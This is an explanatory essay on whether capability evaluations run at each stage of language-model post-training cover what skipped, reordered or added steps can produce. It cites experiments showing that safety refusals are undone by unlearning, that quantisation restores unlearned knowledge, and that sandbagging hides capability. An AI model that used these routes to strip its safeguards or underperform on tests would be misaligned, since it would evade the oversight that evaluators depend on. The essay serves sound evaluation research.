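# Do Capability Evaluations Run at Each Stage of Post-Training Cover What the Stages Can Produce Together?

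## How a model is trained and tested before release

Capability evaluations test what an AI model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these evaluations to find out whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They train a model in several stages and test it at a few points in the process. After the developer's tests and the model's release, other people write new prompts, connect the model to tools or train it further on their own data, all of which can change what it does.

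### The stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Training adjusts the weights so that some continuations become more probable and others less.

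Training begins with pretraining on a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Pretraining turns a function that produces noise into one with broad knowledge of language and the world. The resulting base model is awkward to use because it only continues text. Given a question, it may well add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper, instead of answering.

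Post-training is all training after pretraining, and developers usually do it in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on examples of the desired output, such as requests with good answers, so that by default it answers a request instead of continuing a document. In preference training, people or a second model compare answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more probable. This changes which of several possible answers the model gives and whether it refuses. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own attempts, which a reward scores. Preference training is usually a form of RL in which the reward is based on human judgement. In another form of RL, a program checks whether a maths answer is right or code runs, and this changes how often the model completes long tasks correctly. Distillation trains a student model to match the outputs of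 a teacher model, which passes the teacher's behaviour to the student and often means that the behaviour takes less compute to run.

A developer may also try unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge or a specific capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, calls unlearning an ideal that had so far proved technically hard to achieve.

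Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) differ in where their training text comes from. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a survey organized around this difference. SFT uses text from outside the model, so it can show the model text it would rarely write unprompted. RL mostly uses what the model produces. A reward can strengthen only the attempts a model makes, and those depend on its earlier training. The same RL run may therefore strengthen quite different behaviors in two different starting models.

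### One imaginary model and its tests

Suppose a company makes a model called Heron. After pretraining, Heron goes through SFT on worked answers, then preference training, which includes a lot of practice at refusing. Next come a long RL run on programming and mathematics and a short unlearning run aimed at some parts of virology. Finally, the company distils Heron into a smaller model, Heron Mini. A pipeline is a particular sequence of steps applied to a particular starting model. A step is any operation that changes what a model does, whether it alters the weights, as fine-tuning and unlearning do, or only the way people use the model, as a new prompt or tool does. Each copy of the weights that the company saves along the way is a checkpoint.

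The company runs its first tests on an early checkpoint, such as the one after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). These tests are mostly automated and consist of question banks and small programming tasks. The model is still unfinished, so the company uses the results as an early warning and to see a trend.

In later tests, Heron may refuse to answer. If it declines every question about pathogens, it scores zero on a pathogen test no matter how much it knows. So the company makes a separate version that does not refuse, either by leaving out the refusal training or by undoing it with more training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 calls such a version "helpful-only". The company starts Heron's helpful-only version from the model as it was after SFT and gives it a shorter RL run, because a second full run would be expensive. It tests this version for dangerous knowledge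 and then stops using it.

Testers examine the near-final version, or release candidate, most thoroughly. They put it in a scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, and give it tasks that take many steps. If the results look acceptable, the company builds the model into a product with a chat window, web search, and filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The released system then gets its own round of red-teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries and deliberately search for harmful or unwanted behaviour. According to Shah and colleagues, capability evaluations show whether a model needs safeguards, and red-teaming shows whether those safeguards are sufficient.

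Real development is less orderly than this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers alternating between post-training and tests until the model meets its specification. But even the simplified sequence leaves some versions of the model untested. Nobody has tested a Heron that had the full RL run and does not refuse, the release candidate after a customer has trained it on ten thousand chemistry papers, or Heron Mini inside a scaffold built by someone else.

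Stage-by-stage evaluation means testing only the checkpoints that the developer's pipeline passes through. Testing the helpful-only version departs slightly from this, since no one intends to release it. Joint evaluation means testing pipelines chosen to cover different combinations and orders of steps, including ones the developer did not use.

### What a score leaves open

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition from philosophy under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". By this definition, Heron could be capable of something it has never done. The paper also separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it. A test records performance, and we can only infer competence from it.

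A high score on a sound test is fairly good evidence that a system has the capability. A low score is more ambiguous, because the system's tendencies can also lower it. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, call these tendencies propensities and argue that capability alone cannot predict behaviour. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates this with risk aversion. An agent with enough skill for a task can still fail because it has almost no risk aversion and acts recklessly, or because it has somewhat too much and is paralysed. Sandbagging is an awkward special case in which a system performs below its capability on a test, either strategically or as a result of training.

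Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out capabilities that a model has but does not show by default. They rewrite the prompt, allow more attempts, improve the scaffold, or fine-tune the model a little. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's measured test score and the score it could reach with a stated amount of further elicitation. A model has no single elicitation gap, because a week of further work would give a different gap than a year.

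Fine-tuning raises a difficulty here because it can teach a model a new capability as well as bring out one it already has. If Heron fails a test but passes after training on five hundred examples, it may be unclear which happened. The difference matters because someone who only has to bring out a capability may need little more than a few examples in the right format, while someone who has to teach it must first obtain the knowledge.

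Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to draw the line with a notion they call accessible support: the behaviours a model can practically produce within finite budgets. Training that shifts probability among those behaviours is elicitation, and training that changes the set is creation. They start from the common form of RL that rewards good answers and penalises drift away from the original model. The best possible outcome of such training has a simple form:

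q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

Here p₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, q(y) is that probability after training, R(y) is the reward for the answer, and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to the original. Training reweights the original model's probabilities.

Suppose Heron solves a certain task once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward is 1 for a solution and 0 for anything else. The formula gives a success rate of about 1.5% with β at 0.2, and 69% with β at 0.1. It only increases a success rate that was already above zero, though the result can look like a new skill. A tester who made 100 attempts before training would have had about a 1% chance of seeing a success, and could reasonably conclude that the skill was new. A tester who made 100,000 attempts would have seen about ten successes, and could reasonably conclude that it was not. Li and Liu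 accept that what counts as accessible depends on the base model, the sampling method, the signal that identifies a success and the computing budget.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once in unlimited attempts, for a given depth of interaction. Under this definition, training expands capability only if it adds a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts; otherwise it has at most made the model more reliable. But Li and Liu observe that a language model gives a great many sequences of tokens a probability above zero. If attempts are literally unlimited, hardly any problems fall outside the boundary. In practice, evaluators have to choose a number of attempts, and whether training has expanded capability then depends on that number.

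Long tasks add a further complication. If a task takes twenty moves and Heron gets each one right one time in ten, its chance of completing the task is one in a hundred billion billion, so no tester will ever see it succeed. Li and Liu say that such a task lies behind a barrier. If training raises the success rate on each move to nine in ten, Heron completes the task about 12% of the time, although no single move was new to it. Zhao and colleagues argue more generally that when training makes one rare but crucial action reliable, the model may become able to do everything that follows from that action. Two training steps that each seem only to polish existing skills can therefore enable a task together that neither enables alone. Zhao and colleagues also describe the opposite, which they call support attrition, where a stage of training removes behaviour that was effectively available at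 an earlier checkpoint.

Researchers have not settled whether RL in general gives a model new abilities. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) argues that current RL mostly refines the search within regions the base model can already access. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL with checkable rewards builds new composite abilities out of simpler ones. The dispute matters less for a release decision than it seems to, because the company has a problem either way if fifty dollars' worth of fine-tuning gets Heron to design a working attack on a power station.

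### Who can reach what

That suggests asking about cost and access instead. A model's reachable set is all the behaviours that a named actor could obtain from it with stated steps, access and budget. The term means very little without the actor, as a comparison of four people who might want something from Heron shows.

A chat user can access only the released system. She can rephrase a request, split it into harmless-looking pieces, try a thousand times, and paste the answers into her own programs. The filters stay on, and the company can close her account.

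A customer who uses a fine-tuning service can do all that and can also upload training examples. The company trains a private copy of Heron on them and runs it on its own machines, so it can inspect the data and keep its filters in place. The customer never holds the weights and can use only the kinds of training the company offers. Outsiders can't easily tell how much these limits matter. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, wrote in an early guide that significantly better agents seemed likely to be possible, "especially with access to model weights or a more flexible finetuning API".

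If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and apply whatever steps they like in any order. They could train the refusals away, run their own RL, then attach a scaffold, with no one filtering or monitoring what they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that a developer cannot recall such a model after release. But downloaders have only the published checkpoint, and lack the base model, the training data and the helpful-only version unless the company published those too.

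The developer has all of these, along with the staff who made them and usually the most computing power. Judged by access alone, its reachable set is the largest of the four, but budgets can change the ranking. The company's testers may have two weeks, while people outside have as long as they like. Shah and colleagues warn that an adversary may put in much more effort than the developer's testers did, so they would give a red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

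People can also move from one kind of access to another. A thief who copies the weights of a closed model has, in effect, the same access as a holder of open weights. A chat user who collects enough of Heron's answers can use them to train a different model, which is distillation without the developer's consent.

Coverage is how much of a reachable set the tests have examined. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) represents it as one shape inside another. The inner shape is what evaluators have observed, the outer shape is what is possible, and the gap between them is what the evaluation has missed. Better elicitation enlarges the inner shape. The outer shape depends on what access a person has to the model, so the same tests may cover most of what a chat user could get from Heron but very little of what someone who has its weights could get.

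Suppose Heron passes every test at every checkpoint the company evaluates. Can someone still get a dangerous behaviour out of it by combining steps that the company tested separately, changing their order, or adding another step at the end? If so, how large is this gap in coverage likely to be, and for which actors? There are far too many pipelines to test them all, so a developer needs to know which combinations it should test and what it could honestly claim about a model that passed.

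## Why passing every stage does not clear the combinations

A pipeline can be written as an ordered list of steps, with f as the resulting model's score on some fixed test. Then f(A, B) is the score after step A followed by step B, f(B, A) is the score after the same steps in reverse, and f() is the starting model's score. Heron's pipeline has five steps: SFT, preference training, RL, unlearning and distillation. Stage-by-stage evaluation measures f for the base model and again after each step, which gives the company six values. If all six are reassuringly low, whether the company can conclude anything about the other values of f depends on how the steps affect one another.

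### Counting the pipelines

Suppose someone can use each of Heron's five steps at most once, in any order. There is one pipeline with no steps, five with one step, and 20 with two, because there are five choices for the first step and four for the second. Counting up to five steps in the same way gives a total of 326 pipelines, of which the stage tests cover six. If each step also comes in three strengths, such as a short, medium or long run, there are 40,696 pipelines.

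| Steps used | Pipelines | Pipelines with three strengths per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 180 |
| 3 | 60 | 1,620 |
| 4 | 120 | 9,720 |
| 5 | 120 | 29,160 |
| Total | 326 | 40,696 |

A sixth step would raise the 326 to 1,957, and ten steps would raise it to nearly ten million. If people can repeat a step, the number has no upper limit.

The large number of untested cases, 326, matters only if the stages of post-training affect each other. Car makers don't need to crash-test every combination of paint, radio and seat fabric, because the paint has no effect on the brakes. Many of the 326 are also pointless, and no one would build them.

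### When two steps do more than their sum

Here is what such an effect would look like, with invented numbers. A model scores 5% on a set of hard chemistry tasks. Step A, further training on chemistry papers, brings it to 8%. Step B, a better scaffold, brings the original model to 10%. Step A adds 3 points and step B adds 5, so someone who had seen only these results might expect 13% from using both. The model with both scores 60%. The interaction is the part of the score that the separate gains fail to predict:

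f(A, B) − f(A) − f(B) + f() = 60 − 8 − 10 + 5 = 47 points

Adding percentage-point gains is a slightly crude way to predict a score, since the same gain may not be equally hard to get at 5% and at 50%. Statisticians often add gains in log-odds instead, which allows for this. That method predicts about 16% here, so the result is still surprising.

An interaction like this could arise when a task needs both the knowledge in the chemistry papers and the scaffold's support for working over many steps, since neither is enough alone. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a simple version of this point. Suppose any system with capabilities u₁ and u₂ also gains a forbidden capability, f*. A system with only u₁ or only u₂ is then safe, but combining the two systems produces an unsafe one. Spera grants that the underlying mathematics is old and that security researchers have for decades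 studied attackers who combine harmless-looking permissions.

The proof treats capabilities as either present or absent and doesn't model training steps or their order, so it shows only that separate checks can fail, not how often they do. In public collections of tasks that require an AI system to use several software tools, Spera found that 42.6% of the examples had at least one step that needed two or more earlier results together. This suggests that such dependencies are common in ordinary tool use, but the figure doesn't measure how many of them lead to anything dangerous. Spera works for a company with a provisional patent on the checking method, and other groups have not yet repeated the measurement.

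Stage-by-stage evaluation catches some interactions between steps. If the company applies step A and then step B, the checkpoint after B scores 60% and the testers see it. They miss the interaction if they try A and B on separate copies of the model, or if a customer supplies B after release. They can also miss it if a third step suppresses the combined effect. Suppose the model scores 5% at the start, 8% after A, 4% after a round of unlearning, and 6% after B. The testers could not tell from these scores that the same pipeline without the unlearning would reach 60%.

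The score at one checkpoint also does not reliably predict what the next step will do. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training: When High SFT Scores Mislead and What to Use Instead* (2025) warns that a model with a high score after SFT can be a poor starting point for RL. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* that developers combine the stages into long pipelines, yet the stages are "typically designed and evaluated in isolation".

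### Why the order can matter

Two steps commute if applying them in either order gives the same model. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) proposes Order Sensitivity, a measure of how far two steps are from commuting. In its simplest form, it is the absolute difference between f(A, B) and f(B, A). Steps can interact strongly and still have an Order Sensitivity of zero. In the chemistry example, the model might score 60% whichever step came first.

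Training steps generally don't commute, and the reason is fairly simple. Gradient descent, the usual method of training, moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. That direction depends on where the weights are. Training on dataset A moves them, so by the time training on dataset B begins, the best direction for B has changed a little. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, gives the resulting difference for one small update on each dataset:

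θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Here θ_AB is the list of weights after A then B, and η is the size of the update. The gradients g_A and g_B give the slope of each loss at the starting point, and the Hessians H_A and H_B describe how those slopes change as the weights move. The part in brackets is called a commutator, or Lie bracket. If it is zero, the two orders give the same weights, except for an error proportional to η³, which is tiny when η is small. The formula holds only if the losses are smooth near the starting point.

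It also applies only close to that point. Sweeney used the bracket to predict which of two orders would give a lower loss on a third dataset. For instruction fine-tuning, the predictions were right 98.1% of the time with one update per dataset and 73.1% of the time with twenty, where guessing would get 50%. Real training stages often run for far more than twenty updates. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) treats whether the formula holds over hundreds of updates as an open empirical question. In that paper's small image classifiers, the size of the bracket early in training on a new task was a fairly good guide to the eventual order effect if the network had learned the old task well, but a poor one if it had only half learned it.

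### A case small enough to work by hand

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, study a model simple enough to follow to the end. Linear regression predicts a target by multiplying the inputs by weights and adding up the results. In their two-stage ridge regression, each stage picks the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

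(squared error on this stage's data) + μ · (squared distance from the previous weights)

The second term is a penalty that keeps each stage close to where the previous one ended, roughly as a short fine-tuning run would.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ that starts at 0, and μ is 1. Datasets A and B each have one example with input 1, and the target is 1 in A and 0 in B. The model's prediction for that input is θ, and the best θ at each stage is halfway between the target and the previous θ. Training on A and then B takes θ from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. Training on B and then A leaves θ at 0 and then takes it to 0.5. Both models were trained on the same data with the same method, but the second model's prediction is twice the first's.

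Suppose both models then go through the same later step. Yu and colleagues use unlearning by gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the error on chosen examples, called the forget set. If the forget set is one example with input 1 and target y, and the step size is 0.1, each update adds 0.2 · (θ − y) to θ. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels y, so every update multiplies the difference between the two models' θ by 1.2. The difference grows from 0.25 to about 1.5 after ten updates and about 9.6 after twenty.

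This is a problem for anyone who wants to unlearn dataset B. The usual ideal, which Yu and colleagues call Retrain Equivalence, is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on B. In this example, such a model predicts 0.5. The model that learned A last already predicts 0.5 before unlearning begins, and each update moves it further away. The model that learned B last reaches 0.52 after four updates, but by then the other is at 1.04. No single number of updates is right for both, and someone who has only the final weights may not know which dataset the model learned last.

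Other later steps would shrink the difference. Ordinary gradient descent on the same example, with the same step size, would multiply it by 0.8 each time, so the order of the earlier stages would gradually stop mattering. An early difference in training order may therefore grow or fade, depending on what someone does to the model next.

### What the theorem proves

Yu and colleagues prove a general version for models with many weights. Let Δ be the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning, and let Δ_U be the part of Δ that lies along the directions of the forget set's inputs. After t updates, once t is past some starting value t₀, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on m test examples is at least

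(σ² · ‖Δ_U‖² / 4m) · (1 + ρ)^(2t)

Here ρ is the rate at which unlearning stretches the difference (0.2 in the example above), and σ measures how much of the stretched directions the test examples reveal. Both are positive, so the bound grows exponentially with t. Therefore, for any tolerance, at most one of the two models can be within that tolerance of the ideal retrained model after enough updates.

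The theorem assumes that the model is linear and that each stage finds the exact minimum. It also assumes that the training data come from continuous distributions, that no forget-set input is a combination of the others, and that there are at least as many random test examples as forget-set examples. Yu and colleagues describe the setting as overparametrised, meaning the model has more weights than the data can determine. Under these assumptions, the probability that the two orders give identical weights is zero. They would do so for every choice of targets only if the inputs of A were orthogonal to those of B, which means roughly that training on the two datasets adjusts separate parts of the model.

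A probability of zero is less alarming than it sounds, because weights that differ only in the ninth decimal place still count as different. A difference that small would need many updates of exponential growth before anyone noticed it.

The theorem and the example don't prove the same thing for language models, and Yu and colleagues say that a similar analysis of deep neural networks would be hard. The cancellation in the example happens because, in linear regression with squared error, the gradient changes at a constant rate as the weights move. In a neural network that rate varies, so there is no fixed multiplier. The theorem also describes what happens eventually, whereas engineers stop gradient ascent early because a long run ruins the model. Yu and colleagues therefore tested language models directly. Even if the theorem extended perfectly to language models, it would only describe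 differences in predictions, which need not be differences in dangerous capability. For example, two Herons could make different predictions on text about poetry and be equally bad at virology.

Still, one counterexample is enough to disprove a general rule. Even in one of the simplest models in statistics, you can't predict what a later step will do just from knowing which datasets someone used.

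### Steps skipped, reordered or added

The company still has 320 pipelines to worry about. Of these, 26 keep Heron's steps in the original order but skip at least one step that came before one they keep. The other 294 change the order, and 119 of those use all five steps. The count excludes pipelines that include anyone else's steps.

Training Heron with the full RL run but no refusal training is an example of skipping a step. The company can build this version by going back to an earlier checkpoint. If the company has published the base model, outsiders can also start there and choose which kinds of training to run, though with their own data. Someone with only the released weights can train against the refusals, but that adds a new step and may not produce the same model as skipping refusal training. Skipping a step is most worrying when that step suppressed the dangerous behaviour.

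Reordering is mostly the developer's concern, because it requires an early checkpoint and usually the original training data. Outsiders can only choose the order of the steps they run themselves. For developers, the order is still an open choice. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* lists attempts to alternate SFT with RL or to merge them. *SRFT* (2025) reports that SFT after RL gave consistently worse results on reasoning tests than SFT before it. A company that changes the order for its next model therefore can't assume that the old test results still apply.

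Nearly anyone can add a step, even if it is only a new prompt, and people already retrain small open models in many ways. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) collected examples from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. The examples included models retrained for programming or cybersecurity, and models whose refusals had been deliberately removed. The collection favours well-documented models, so it shows what people do but not how often they do it.

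Adding a training step may or may not change an earlier evaluation result. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that fine-tuning three models on an ordinary set of instructions and answers made their responses to harmful requests substantially more harmful. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, further harmless training left the models' rate of misaligned answers roughly unchanged. Both experiments measured what models tend to do, so they don't show how much capability an added step would bring out.

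### When the stage tests are enough

Suppose first that the steps don't interact, so each one changes the score by the same amount whatever came before it. Then the six stage tests are enough, because the change from one checkpoint to the next is the effect of that step in every pipeline. Say the base model scores 5% and the five steps change this by +3, +5, +6, −4 and +2 points (invented numbers again). The highest score any of the 326 pipelines could reach is 21%, by skipping the step that lowers the score. If the company's danger level is 30%, it has cleared all of them with six tests.

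Small interactions would also be tolerable. Five steps form ten pairs. If those five changes are the effect of each step alone on the base model, each pair adds at most δ points to its separate effects in either order, and larger groups add nothing more, then no pipeline can score above 21 + 10δ. The company stays below 30% as long as δ is less than 0.9. The pair in the chemistry example added 47 points. Any such bound is hard to justify because no theory supplies one for language models. Somebody has to measure combinations to get it, although a well-designed experiment needs far fewer runs than the full count.

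If the steps commute, their order doesn't matter, and the 326 pipelines reduce to 32 sets of steps. The stage tests cover six of those sets, which account for 154 of the pipelines. To clear the rest, which skip steps, the company would also need to know that adding a step never removes a capability. Spera proves the matching result for sets of capabilities, that every part of a safe set is safe if additions never take anything away. If both conditions held for Heron, one good test of the final model would clear all 326 pipelines.

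Post-training violates the second condition by design, because refusal training and unlearning are meant to remove things the model would otherwise do. Testing a helpful-only version avoids this problem for refusals, but only if the rest of its training is the same, and Heron's helpful-only version had a shorter RL run.

Commuting is also a strong condition. Two orders can't be expected to agree exactly, but a release decision only requires their scores to be close on the tests that matter, which can happen even when the weights differ. Sweeney shows that, for small updates, the effect of order on a particular loss depends only on the part of the difference in weights that lies along that loss's gradient. Two orders may therefore be practically interchangeable for chemistry but quite different for programming.

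The stage tests would also be enough if nobody could take a further step. A model that only sorts a bank's email into six folders, and never shows anyone text it generates, nearly meets this condition until someone steals the weights or the bank retrains it. A chatbot doesn't meet it, because every user can write a new prompt and many can attach a scaffold. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can never meet this condition for that model, so it has to show that the steps people are likely to add interact only weakly with its own, or test them together.

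## Experiments on the order of training steps

To find out how much order matters, researchers have to train the same starting model on the same data, with the same settings, once in each order. Few published experiments do this. More often, researchers change an early stage and observe the effect on a later one, which measures an interaction between the two stages but not the effect of swapping them.

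### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Acikgoz and colleagues ran such experiments on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. In the main series, a teacher with 14 billion weights trains a student with 4 billion, and the score is the average accuracy on six maths benchmarks and one science benchmark. They use on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own answers and the teacher scores each token up or down according to whether it gives it a higher or lower probability than the student did. Before this training, the student scores 18.9% and the teacher 42.1%.

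With distillation alone, the student's score peaked at 33.6% and then fell to 29.2% by the end of the 200 updates. When a short run of SFT on the teacher's correct answers came first, the student peaked at 35.4% and finished at 35.3%. The warm-up added less than two points to the peak and about six to the final score, so its main benefit was preventing the later decline.

RL had a stranger effect. It raised the student to 38.5%, within four points of the teacher, and distillation from that same teacher then dragged it down to 28.4%. Meanwhile the student's token probabilities moved closer to the teacher's, so the distillation was succeeding by its own measure. Each step was useful alone: RL added 19.6 points and distillation 10.3. Together they added only 9.5, which gives an interaction of

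28.4 − 38.5 − 29.2 + 18.9 = −20.4 points

A negative interaction means that the combined model is weaker than the stages' separate effects would suggest. That may offer only limited reassurance about dangerous abilities here, because the final model also scores ten points below an earlier checkpoint. Stage-by-stage evaluation would catch that drop if testers examined the earlier checkpoint as thoroughly as the final one. Accuracy alone can't show whether the student lost the ability or only stopped showing it. When Acikgoz and colleagues applied RL to other students whose scores had slipped during distillation, those students regained part of what they had lost.

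Another experiment improved the teacher with RL, raising its score from 42.1% to about 57%. A fresh student distilled from the improved teacher scored 42.2% instead of 29.2%. With both the better teacher and the SFT warm-up, the student scored 43.8%. Adding the separate gains predicts 48.3%, so this interaction is also negative, at −4.5 points. The comparison is slightly confounded because the combined pipeline used a shorter warm-up and took its examples from the improved teacher. Still, the student's ability depended heavily on training that changed only the teacher's weights. If the company improves Heron's teacher and repeats an otherwise identical distillation, its old tests of Heron Mini no longer apply to the resulting model.

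Acikgoz and colleagues ran RL and distillation in both orders, though not to test the effect of order. RL followed by distillation ended at 28.4%. Distillation followed by RL ended between 38.5% and 43.1%, depending on how long the distillation lasted. The difference of 10 to 15 points can't be taken as the Order Sensitivity, because the data used for each method also changed with the order. The first step always used a collection of problems called OpenThoughts-Math, and the second always used DAPO-Math. The lengths of the steps differed as well.

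The swapped datasets may not explain much of the gap, since distillation on its own scored 28.8% with one and 29.2% with the other. A more likely explanation is that the last step has the most influence on the final model. RL rewards correct answers, while this kind of distillation rewards agreement with a teacher that is wrong more than half the time. That would be a real effect of order, but confirming it requires a run that keeps each dataset with the same step when the order changes.

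The closest experiment to a true reordering is a small case study by Acikgoz and colleagues with a 1.7-billion-parameter student. They saved four versions of the teacher from successive points in its RL run, and the student learned from each in turn through SFT and a short distillation. When the teachers went from least to most trained, the student reached 21.4% on four benchmarks, the best final score among the schedules they tried. With the order reversed, the improvement did not last. They ran each schedule only once and stopped each distillation where the score peaked, and the length limit cut off some of the training answers.

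So none of their comparisons runs the same steps on the same data in both orders. They call post-training updates "naturally order-dependent", which is plausible and is what the small-update formula in the previous section would predict. But they measured how a step's effect depends on the step before it, mostly in one student and one teacher. The company can't use these results to estimate how much a Heron trained with the steps in a different order would differ from the one it tested.

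### The same data in a different order

Yu and colleagues trained five language models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights, on the same four datasets in different orders. One dataset contained general instructions with good answers, one contained facts about invented authors, and one contained worked solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The fourth was a safety dataset of harmful questions, each with a refusal beginning "Sorry, I can not assist you". The safety dataset came first, second, third or last, and the other three stayed in the same relative order.

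Each of the resulting 20 models then went through the same unlearning run, which tried to make it forget the refusals. In effect, this removes the model's safety training. Yu and colleagues used gradient ascent and two gentler methods, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and a simplified version called SimNPO, which push less hard as the unwanted answers become rare. They measured forgetting as the fall in the average log-probability of the refusal and 20 similar phrases. These are the falls after one pass of gradient ascent over the safety data:

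| Safety stage | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

The scale is logarithmic, so the differences are larger than they look. Assuming natural logarithms, the smallest Llama model became about 2,700 times less likely to give these refusals if it had learned them first, but only about 1.2 times less likely if it had learned them last. The two largest models changed less overall, at least partly because Yu and colleagues gave them smaller unlearning updates. The unlearning run made Qwen2.5 14B more likely to give the refusals when the safety stage came last.

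Unlearning is slowest when it immediately follows the learning it is meant to undo, which Yu and colleagues call a recency effect. The effect appears in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Their text mentions one exception, but their results contain two, both for Qwen models with SimNPO. Moving the safety stage from third place to last only swaps it with one neighbouring stage, so for most of these models a single swap considerably changed the outcome of the next step.

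The effect on the models' other abilities also varied with order, but with no such simple pattern. After gradient ascent, Qwen2.5 14B gained about 6 points on GSM8K if the safety stage had come first and lost 22.5 if it had come third. Yu and colleagues record gains for Llama 2 13B at all four positions, ranging from 12 points to 36, with the largest when the safety stage came last. Yet they describe the spread as a difference in how much accuracy the models lost. Perhaps safety training had made the model refuse ordinary maths problems too, and removing the newly learned refusals let it answer them again. If so, the model would have scored below its actual ability on a maths test taken straight after safety training.

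In both the 1-billion and the 8-billion-parameter Llama experiments, a pair of models with different training orders gave nearly identical predictions on the test prompts before unlearning, then diverged once it began. The training order had left a difference in the weights that didn't show up in the test but emerged during unlearning. This is a particular problem for anyone who relies on checkpoint tests, because an evaluator comparing such a pair on those prompts would have called them equivalent.

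In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues wrote 40 harmful requests and gave each one a refusal and two compliant answers that differed only in wording. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the refusals, the first wording and the second wording in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn only the second wording. All six models became less likely to produce it. The first wording also became much less likely in the two models trained on the second wording first, but it survived in the other four. If the evaluators had checked only the second wording, all six models would have looked equally safe.

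These experiments are the best evidence here that order matters in language models, since the starting model, datasets and later step are the same in every comparison. They are limited as evidence about dangerous capabilities because the main experiment concerns refusals, which are a tendency, and only the maths results resemble a capability test. Yu and colleagues also used LoRA, which reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training only a small set of added weights. They had the resources to repeat only some of the runs with different random seeds. In the repeats for the smallest Qwen model, the differences between orders persisted, but runs with the same order also diverged as unlearning went on.

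The experiments support putting safety training last to make it harder to remove, but only against these three unlearning methods, applied immediately. If a customer fine-tunes the model first, safety training is no longer the last stage, and in most of these models adding a later stage made the refusals much easier to remove.

### Rounding the weights after unlearning

Quantisation, which most people wouldn't think of as training, can also undo unlearning. It stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Developers and people who download models both do it routinely. Quantisation rounds every weight to the nearest value on a coarse grid, which can erase small changes. For example, if a weight was 0.31 before unlearning and 0.33 afterwards, and the grid allows only multiples of 0.1, both values round to 0.3 and the change to that weight is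 lost.

Developers usually want unlearning to make small changes to a model, since large ones damage its other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods designed to limit this damage. The unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after quantisation to 4 bits per weight.

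Fine-tuning can also reverse unlearning, but it requires training data and some skill. Quantisation doesn't teach the model anything, so the knowledge that reappears must have been in the weights already. This is an unusually clear example of a combination that stage tests miss. The checkpoint passes after unlearning, and quantisation isn't known for adding capabilities, but quantising that checkpoint restores most of what the company removed. This combination is also one of the easiest to test, because the company itself can quantise Heron before running the virology questions.

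### Comparing released checkpoints

Controlled experiments are expensive, and academic groups can usually afford them only for small models. Comparing checkpoints that a developer has already published is cheaper. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. OLMo 3's developers trained two branches from one base model. The Instruct branch answers directly, while the Think branch writes out its reasoning first. Both branches go through SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), and finally RL. DPO is a form of preference training that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

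Latif and colleagues gave each checkpoint harmful requests from two public collections, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and used another AI model to judge the answers. The unsafe rate is the share of final answers that gave substantive help with the request:

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
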